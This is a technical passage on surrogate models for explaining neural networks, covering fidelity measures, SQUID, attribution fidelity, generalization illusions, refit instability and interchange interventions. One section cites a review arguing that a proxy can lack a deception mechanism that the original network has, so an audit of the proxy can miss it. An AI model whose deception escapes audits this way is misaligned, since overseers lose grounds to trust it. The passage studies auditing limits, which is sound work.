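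If a surrogate is too small for the whole task, the builder can restrict it to fewer inputs. Poyiadzi and colleagues treat coverage, fidelity and complexity as quantities to trade off. For example, a builder might fix the size of a tree and the lowest acceptable fidelity, then look for the largest region where such a tree exists. If two surrogates have equal fidelity and complexity, Poyiadzi and colleagues prefer the one with greater coverage, because people can rely on it for more inputs.

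In tests on circles of different sizes around one input, decision trees with no size limit became smaller as the circle shrank and still matched the network well. Shrinking the circle also changed a linear model's explanation, with one feature counting towards a class in the largest circle but against it in smaller ones. The linear models described the network reasonably within their own circles, so a coefficient means little unless the builder also states the region.

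To see how much of this variation was chance, the team fitted 500 surrogates at each radius, each on a new sample of 200 points. The surrogates differed slightly more from one another in larger circles. These experiments all used toy or tabular data. For sequences, the builder has to find a different kind of region, such as texts on one topic or strings below a certain length. Limiting nesting depth works for balanced brackets, since a six-state automaton can check a single type of bracket up to depth 4 (one state for each depth from 0 to 4 and one for rejected strings).

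Fitting the surrogate to a smaller region of inputs doesn't help with every kind of failure. It can't supply a feature the surrogate lacks, although that feature may matter less in some regions. If the teacher is erratic, a very small region can make the fit worse, because the irregularities then account for most of the variation in the teacher's outputs.

### Modelling the noise

A surrogate can also smooth over the irregularities by covering a moderately large region and treating what it can't explain as noise. *Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models* (Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues, 2024) introduced SQUID, which does this for networks that use DNA sequences to predict measurements such as how accessible a stretch of DNA is to proteins.

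SQUID starts with one DNA sequence and makes 100,000 variants of it, changing each base with a probability of 10%. The network predicts a value for each variant, and SQUID fits a surrogate with three parts:

$$\phi = \sum_{l} \theta_{l,\,x_l}, \qquad \hat{y} = g(\phi), \qquad y \sim p(y \mid \hat{y})$$

The first part adds up an effect $\theta$ for the base $x_l$ at each position $l$. The second part, the curve $g$, converts the total into the most likely prediction $\hat{y}$. The third part describes how widely the network's actual predictions $y$ scatter around $\hat{y}$, which can be wider at some values than at others.

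The curve matters because the effects of changes to DNA often level off. The protein AP-1, for example, binds to the sequence TGAGTCA. Almost any two changes to those seven bases brought the network's prediction down to near its background level, so a third could lower it only slightly further. A linear surrogate would still subtract the full effect of each change. For one typical sequence, the squared correlation with the network's predictions was 0.58 for a linear surrogate and 0.86 for SQUID's.

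Seitz and colleagues tested how well SQUID resists an erratic teacher, using a network that recognises binding sites for another protein. They saved the network after 11 epochs and again after 211. By epoch 211 it fitted its training data almost perfectly but had not improved on held-out data. Across 100 test sequences, SQUID's explanations of the two versions differed much less than those from three other methods, which score each base without fitting a surrogate to a wide region.

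SQUID also did well against laboratory measurements of the effects of single-base changes at 15 sites linked to disease. With Enformer, one of three networks tested, SQUID's estimates of these effects had an average correlation of 0.48 with the measurements, compared with 0.45 for the network's own predictions. SQUID made similar gains with the other two networks. The surrogate was slightly more accurate than the network, presumably because it had smoothed away some of the network's errors. This helps a biologist, but it hides errors that someone auditing the network would want to see.

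SQUID is a regression method. Someone with a text or heartbeat classifier could apply the same idea to the logit of one class, but would still have to measure fidelity on the labels separately. The method also takes a lot of computation, with 100,000 runs of the network for each sequence, and it explains the network only near that sequence unless the builder generates variants in many different contexts.

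These networks always give the same output for the same sequence, so the "noise" in SQUID's third part is whatever the first two parts fail to predict. Some of it has a pattern. When Seitz and colleagues added an effect for every pair of positions, the surrogate matched the network better on sequences with two AP-1 sites. This adds many parameters, since a stretch of 100 bases has 400 single effects but 79,200 pair effects. Before treating the remaining disagreement as noise, a builder should check whether a richer surrogate can predict it on fresh inputs.

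## When a surrogate agrees with the network and still misleads

A surrogate can mislead even when its fidelity is high, and the builder then lacks the warning sign that low fidelity would provide. This happened with *J-Miner*'s text reader, which matched more labels using less accurate variables.

### Two cues that usually occur together

Suppose a company's network sorts customer emails into complaints and other messages, and labels an email a complaint exactly when it contains "refund". The surrogate's feature list leaves out "refund", so the surrogate learns to use "angry" instead. Of 1,000 test emails, 480 contain both words, 480 contain neither, 20 contain only "refund" and 20 contain only "angry". The two models disagree only on the last 40, so fidelity is 96%. The majority baseline is 50%, and kappa is 0.92.

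When "refund" is deleted from the 480 emails that contain both "refund" and "angry", the network changes its label every time and the surrogate never does. Deleting "angry" instead has the opposite effect. A manager who reads the surrogate will think the network picks out angry customers, when it also picks out polite ones who want their money back.

More test emails from the same source wouldn't reveal much, because the two words would still occur together. But if the company adds a line about its refund policy to every email, the network will label all of them complaints, and fidelity will fall to 50%.

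*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) sets four conditions for a faithful surrogate rule. The rule's outputs must correlate with the model's at 0.85 or higher, its accuracy must be within three percentage points of the model's, and kappa must be at least 0.8. The rule must also still match the model after an intervention that keeps only the components named in the rule. The "angry" rule has a correlation of 0.92 and meets the conditions on correlation and kappa. It also meets the accuracy condition unless either the rule or the network is right on more than 35 of their 40 disagreements. Only an intervention would show that the rule is misleading. For example, the builder could delete every word except "angry" and find that the network no longer labels any of these emails a complaint.

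### Removing the same sentence from both models

Attribution fidelity measures whether removing the same piece of an input changes both models alike. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, define it for tasks with two labels, using the log-odds of the positive label:

$$\ell(x) = \ln P(+ \mid x) - \ln P(- \mid x)$$

The attribution of segment $i$ is the amount by which the log-odds fall when someone removes that segment:

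$$\Delta\ell(x, i) = \ell(x) - \ell(x \text{ without } i)$$

If removing a sentence lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.6, the log-odds fall from 2.20 to 0.41, so the sentence's attribution is 1.79. Prediction fidelity is the squared correlation, $r^2$, between the two models' log-odds over all inputs. Attribution fidelity is the $r^2$ between their attributions over all inputs and segments. Neither is a percentage of matching labels. Both ignore scale, so both can equal 1 even if one model's log-odds always change twice as much as the other's.

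Chlenski and colleagues asked when researchers can draw conclusions about a closed language model by studying an open one. They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The surrogates were opaque language models that had not been trained to imitate their targets. The main test used 3,270 prompts from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. The table gives medians over pairs of models.

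| Prompts compared | Segment removed | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Sentence | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| All | Word | 0.719 | 0.168 |
| Correct answer is "yes" | Sentence | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "no" | Sentence | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "Yes", and both models are right | Sentence | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "No", and both models are right | Sentence | 0.197 | 0.508 |

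Across all prompts, attribution fidelity for sentences was lower than prediction fidelity for every pair of models. The median attribution fidelity was 0.451, well above the noise level of 0.175 from shuffling the attributions and well below the scores of at least 0.913 from repeated sampling.

The lower rows show that much of the prediction fidelity was agreement on the correct answer. The log-odds form one cluster for "yes" and another for "no", and any two competent models share those clusters, which raises $r^2$. Attributions are differences in log-odds, so the clusters cancel out. The gap between prediction and attribution fidelity nearly disappears among prompts with the same correct answer, and it reverses among prompts that both models answer correctly. The reversal is partly a selection effect, because keeping only correct answers narrows the range of the log-odds. The difference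 between 0.718 and 0.451 therefore exaggerates how often models agree for different reasons. But attribution fidelity for sentences stayed between 0.43 and 0.56 in every row, so the models still disagreed substantially about which sentences mattered.

Models with similar internals did not necessarily make their predictions for similar reasons. Among the open models, attention patterns matched closely (median $r^2$ of 0.904), but one model's attention explained almost none of the variation in another's attributions ($r^2$ of 0.002).

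In a case study, Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to find the passage sentence that most influenced GPT-4o's answer. In the third of prompts where one segment supported the answer most strongly, Qwen identified the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% for guessing and 63% for choosing by word overlap. In the other two thirds, it was right only 47% of the time. Restricting the test to prompts on which the surrogate was confident didn't improve the result for this pair or the other eleven they tried.

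Nobody seems to have measured attribution fidelity for a tree or scorecard, but the same procedure applies. The builder deletes a segment, runs the network on the shortened text, recomputes the surrogate's features and compares the changes in the two outputs. If the surrogate gives only labels, the builder has to count label changes. Most deletions change neither label, so almost any surrogate will match the network on most deletions. Two other measures are more informative: the share of deletions changing the network's label that also change the surrogate's, and the share changing the surrogate's label that also change the network's. For single-word deletions in the email example, both shares are zero. *J-Miner*'s word-deletion test checked only how the teacher's output changed.

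Deletion can also produce unnatural text, and the models may be reacting to that. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) instead uses counterfactual inputs, which are versions of a text with one concept changed, and trains a proxy to match the network on both these and ordinary inputs. The proxies were neural networks, but a builder could add edited texts to a tree's fitting data in the same way. With 480 extra copies of emails from which "refund" is missing, the "angry" rule would match the network on only 960 of 1,480 emails, or 65%, and the builder could see that the tree lacked a feature. Editing the texts takes work, because changing a concept such as politeness usually means rewriting the text.

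### Familiar data and new data

Deleting a word is a deliberate way to separate two cues, but cues can also separate when the inputs change. A simplified model may then stop matching the original. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* by simplifying one part of a transformer and leaving the rest unchanged.

They simplified the network's attention in three ways. At each position, the network computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector for every position up to that point. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets. The first simplification kept only the few directions in which these vectors varied most. The second replaced each vector with the nearest of a small set of cluster centres, much as older methods of automaton extraction do with hidden states. They fitted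 both to 1,000 training sequences. The third gave all the weight to the best match, so it needed no data.

The first task was to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. A simplified network that kept only four of the 32 dimensions of the keys and queries made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on new strings with familiar bracket structures. On unfamiliar structures, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified network often gave different answers. The simplified vectors seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, and lost the finer distinctions that the network needed for unfamiliar structures.

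A surrogate can also lead people to overestimate the network. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, the original network was about 75% accurate, while the version that gave all its attention to the best match did slightly better.

The second task was to predict the next character of computer code. Friedman and colleagues trained larger networks on Java functions and simplified one attention head at a time (a head is one of several attention operations that run side by side in a layer). They measured how often the simplified network made the same prediction as the original, counting only characters the original got right. Agreement was consistently lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but deeper nesting in Java code made no visible difference. The gap between Java and the other languages was large for words that had appeared earlier in the same function, and smaller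 for spaces and Java keywords, which depend more on nearby characters. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on the repeated words to 75% in Java and as little as 61% in an unseen language. That head appears to copy earlier text, which requires precise matching.

These experiments did not test surrogates that replace the whole network, such as a decision tree or automaton. It is reasonable to infer that such surrogates have the same problem. Friedman and colleagues suspect that simplifying several components at once would have larger effects.

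A separate study by Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, strengthens the inference. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. In the training data, every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets was also properly nested, so a network could succeed by counting or by checking the nesting. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar data. When tested on 1,000 strings with equal numbers but wrong nesting, such as "))((", some networks accepted nearly all and others rejected most. A few one-layer networks judged these strings by the first symbol alone, which they had not done on familiar strings.

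A surrogate that only counts brackets would therefore have at least 99% fidelity to each of these networks on familiar data, but zero fidelity on the new strings to a network that checks nesting perfectly. The builder cannot reliably determine from tests on familiar data which kind of network they have, and a fidelity guarantee covers only the reference distribution.

The builder needs inputs on which the candidate rules disagree. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to study AI scientifically, recommends changing the data so that the supposed mechanism still works but competing shortcuts fail. Inspecting the network can suggest which rule it will follow. Li and colleagues found attention heads that, on familiar strings, tracked whether closing brackets had come too early. Networks with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on new strings.

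In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied sparse networks used as surrogates for parts of a language model and found that even replacing words with synonyms often changed which of a surrogate's features were most active. They also computed a guaranteed upper limit on the difference between the surrogate and the original over a whole region around each input. Training one surrogate to keep this limit low reduced it by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 most active features provably stayed among the top 20. Some of the instability may come from the language model itself, which changed its predicted next word after 21% of the smallest rewordings.

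### Different rules with equal fidelity

A builder who fits a surrogate twice may get two different sets of rules. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes the Rashomon effect, in which many models are about equally accurate but compute different functions and may explain the same prediction differently. The same can happen with surrogates, which are trained to match the network's output instead of the gold label.

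Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, compared four algorithms for growing model-based trees, which divide the inputs into regions as ordinary decision trees do but fit a small linear model in each leaf. SLIM tries every possible split, while GUIDE, MOB and CTree use statistical tests to choose a feature and then look for the best place to split it. The teachers predicted numbers from artificial data generated by a known formula. The table shows results from 100 runs, each with 1,000 training inputs, for one scenario in which the teacher was an ensemble of trees and the effect of one feature changed smoothly with another.

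| Algorithm | Fidelity on new inputs ($R^2$) | Average leaves | Range of leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM | 0.991 | 14.3 | 8–17 |
| GUIDE | 0.991 | 14.2 | 8–17 |
| MOB | 0.991 | 12.9 | 11–15 |
| CTree | 0.990 | 14.1 | 11–17 |

A builder could not choose among the four methods on fidelity, yet SLIM could return a tree with eight regions on one run and 17 on another. In a second scenario, the formula had four regions with a different linear rule in each. SLIM and GUIDE split on the two features that define those regions and, at the same settings, always produced four leaves. MOB and CTree mostly split on a third feature, whose effect varied between the regions, and needed many more leaves. Their trees would mislead a reader about where the teacher's behaviour changes. Their fidelity was also lower here, so the builder would at least have had a reason to reject them.

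To compare two trees, Herbinger and colleagues used the Rand index. They passed the same $n$ inputs through both trees and looked at every pair of inputs:

$$\text{RI} = \frac{n_{11} + n_{00}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here $n_{11}$ is the number of pairs that share a leaf in both trees, and $n_{00}$ is the number in different leaves in both. If one tree groups four inputs as {1, 2} and {3, 4} and the other as {1, 2, 3} and {4}, they treat three of the six pairs alike, and the index is 0.5. By this measure, MOB and CTree were often more stable than SLIM and GUIDE.

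However, the index needs a baseline. Two unrelated trees, each with 14 leaves of equal size, would score about 0.87 because most pairs of inputs fall in different leaves in both trees. Herbinger and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing only trees with the same number of leaves. A chance-corrected version of the index would help further.

Generating more inputs can make a tree stable. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, test at each node whether the best split would win again on a fresh sample. If the test is inconclusive, they generate more inputs, have the teacher label them and try again. With $n$ inputs so far, the number needed is roughly

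$$n' = n\left(\frac{z_{\text{required}}}{z_{\text{observed}}}\right)^2$$

where $z$ is the difference between the two best splits, divided by its standard error. For a 10% risk of a different choice, $z$ must reach 1.28. If it is only 0.5 after 10,000 inputs, the node needs about 66,000.

In one simulation, Zhou and colleagues grew 100 five-layer trees from the same random forest at each of several limits on the number of inputs per node. All 100 trees had the same structure only when the limit was a million. Fidelity was about 95% and hardly changed as the limit rose, so it could not be used to tell whether the structure was stable. On a depression questionnaire with 88 questions and 836 respondents, 86 of 100 attempts produced the same tree when up to 500,000 inputs were generated per split. Zhou and colleagues point out that this chance variation matters when people read the tree to learn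 about the teacher, but matters less if the tree replaces the teacher, because the tree then makes the decisions.

A builder can check any surrogate for instability as follows:

1. Draw 100 new samples from the reference distribution, or resample the existing inputs with replacement. Label them with the network.
2. Fit a surrogate to each sample with the same algorithm and complexity budget, and measure the fidelity of all 100 on one separate test set.
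3. Among those with nearly equal fidelity, count how often each rule, split or feature appears. For a scorecard, compare the signs and sizes of the weights. For automata that accept or reject, minimise them first, because two minimal automata accept the same strings only if they are identical apart from the names of their states.
4. Measure how often the surrogates agree with each other. Two surrogates that each have 90% fidelity can disagree on up to 20% of inputs.
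5. Report how often each published rule recurred, and don't interpret rules that appeared in only a few of the refits.

A stable rule can still be wrong. If "refund" is missing from the feature list, all 100 refits may use "angry" instead. The builder should therefore repeat the test with different feature lists and use deletions to check the rules that still appear.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that surrogates with similar fidelity can also differ in how fair they make a network look. Someone choosing among them can therefore pick the one that makes the network look fairest.

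### When the surrogate contains nothing harmful

An auditor who finds no objectionable rule in a surrogate cannot conclude that the network has none. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, calls this the proxy fidelity problem. Two networks can give the same output by different internal computations, so a proxy may have no mechanism for deception even if the original has one. The auditor can say only that the search of the proxy found nothing, which is a weak guarantee where safety is at stake.

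The review is mainly about proxies that rebuild a network's internal activations, but its argument applies more strongly to a small tree. Suppose a lending network refuses everyone from one small town, which supplies one in 1,000 applications. A surrogate without this rule loses at most 0.1 percentage points of fidelity, and a random test set of 600 applications has a 55% chance of containing nobody from the town. Even if the builder notices the pattern, a penalty of $\lambda = 0.01$ per leaf will keep it out of the tree, because the rule affects only 0.1% of inputs and adding it would improve fidelity by less than the penalty. The complexity penalty excludes rare rules by design, and these may well include harmful ones.

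Positive findings are easier to check. If the surrogate contains a rule about the town, the auditor can run the network on matched applications that differ only in the address. For negative findings, Barez and colleagues recommend stating exactly what the search covered and adding behavioural and adversarial tests. For a tree, the statement might read, "No rule about place of residence appeared in a tree with eight leaves and 97% fidelity on last year's applications."

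### Swapping values inside the network

Barez and colleagues suggest interchange interventions as one way to narrow the gap between a proxy and its network. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines such an intervention using two inputs, a base and a source. The experimenter runs the model on the base but sets one internal variable to the value it would have on the source. Doing this to both the network and the surrogate shows whether the variable has the same effect in each.

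In the email example, suppose the base is an email with neither word and the source is an email with both. Copying the value of "contains *angry*" from source to base changes the surrogate's label to "complaint". To run the same test on the network, the experimenter has to find the part of the hidden state that encodes "angry", copy its values from the source run into the base run, and let the network compute its label. This network doesn't use the word, so its label stays the same, and the mismatch shows that the surrogate misrepresents how the network classifies emails.

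Interchange intervention accuracy, which *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses as its measure of faithfulness, is the share of swaps after which the two models give the same output:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{b,\,s} \mathbf{1}\big[g_{b \leftarrow s} = f_{b \leftarrow s}\big]$$

Here $g_{b \leftarrow s}$ is the surrogate's label for base $b$ after the swap from source $s$, and $f_{b \leftarrow s}$ is the network's. Over all pairs of the 1,000 emails, the surrogate's label depends only on whether the source contains "angry", and the network's label depends only on whether the base contains "refund". Each condition holds for half of the pairs, independently of the other, so the score is 50%, compared with a fidelity of 96%.

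These tests require access to the network's internals, so an outside auditor who can only query the network is limited to editing inputs. The surrogate needs intermediate variables, such as the tests in a tree or the state of an automaton, and the experimenter needs a mapping from each variable to a group of the network's neurons. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) makes this requirement explicit in its formal definition. For an automaton extracted from a recurrent network, the swap adds information only when it changes only part of the hidden state. If the automaton's state is mapped to the whole hidden state, which seems the easy choice, the swap just gives the network's label for the start of one string joined to the end of another, which an ordinary fidelity test could have checked.

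The choice of swaps also matters, because a thousand inputs give a million pairs for each variable. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* notes that the theory does not specify which interventions to test. *PLOT* (2026) adds that a high score supports the mapping only on the pairs tested and does not prove that the two models compute the same thing.

Interventions on familiar data can also miss a mechanism that matters on unfamiliar data. When Li and colleagues forced every attention head in their bracket networks to attend evenly, accuracy fell by only 0.6% on average on familiar strings but often changed substantially on the new ones. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24. A network may have backup mechanisms that work on familiar inputs and fail on unusual ones, so they regard a negative result from such a test as weak evidence against a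 proposed mechanism.

An average over all swaps can hide where the surrogate fails. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) therefore uses the results of individual swaps to divide the inputs into a region where an interpretation holds and one where it doesn't, and looks for what distinguishes them. The difference may point to a variable that the surrogate lacks. If the builder can't add that variable, the division at least shows where to limit the surrogate's coverage.
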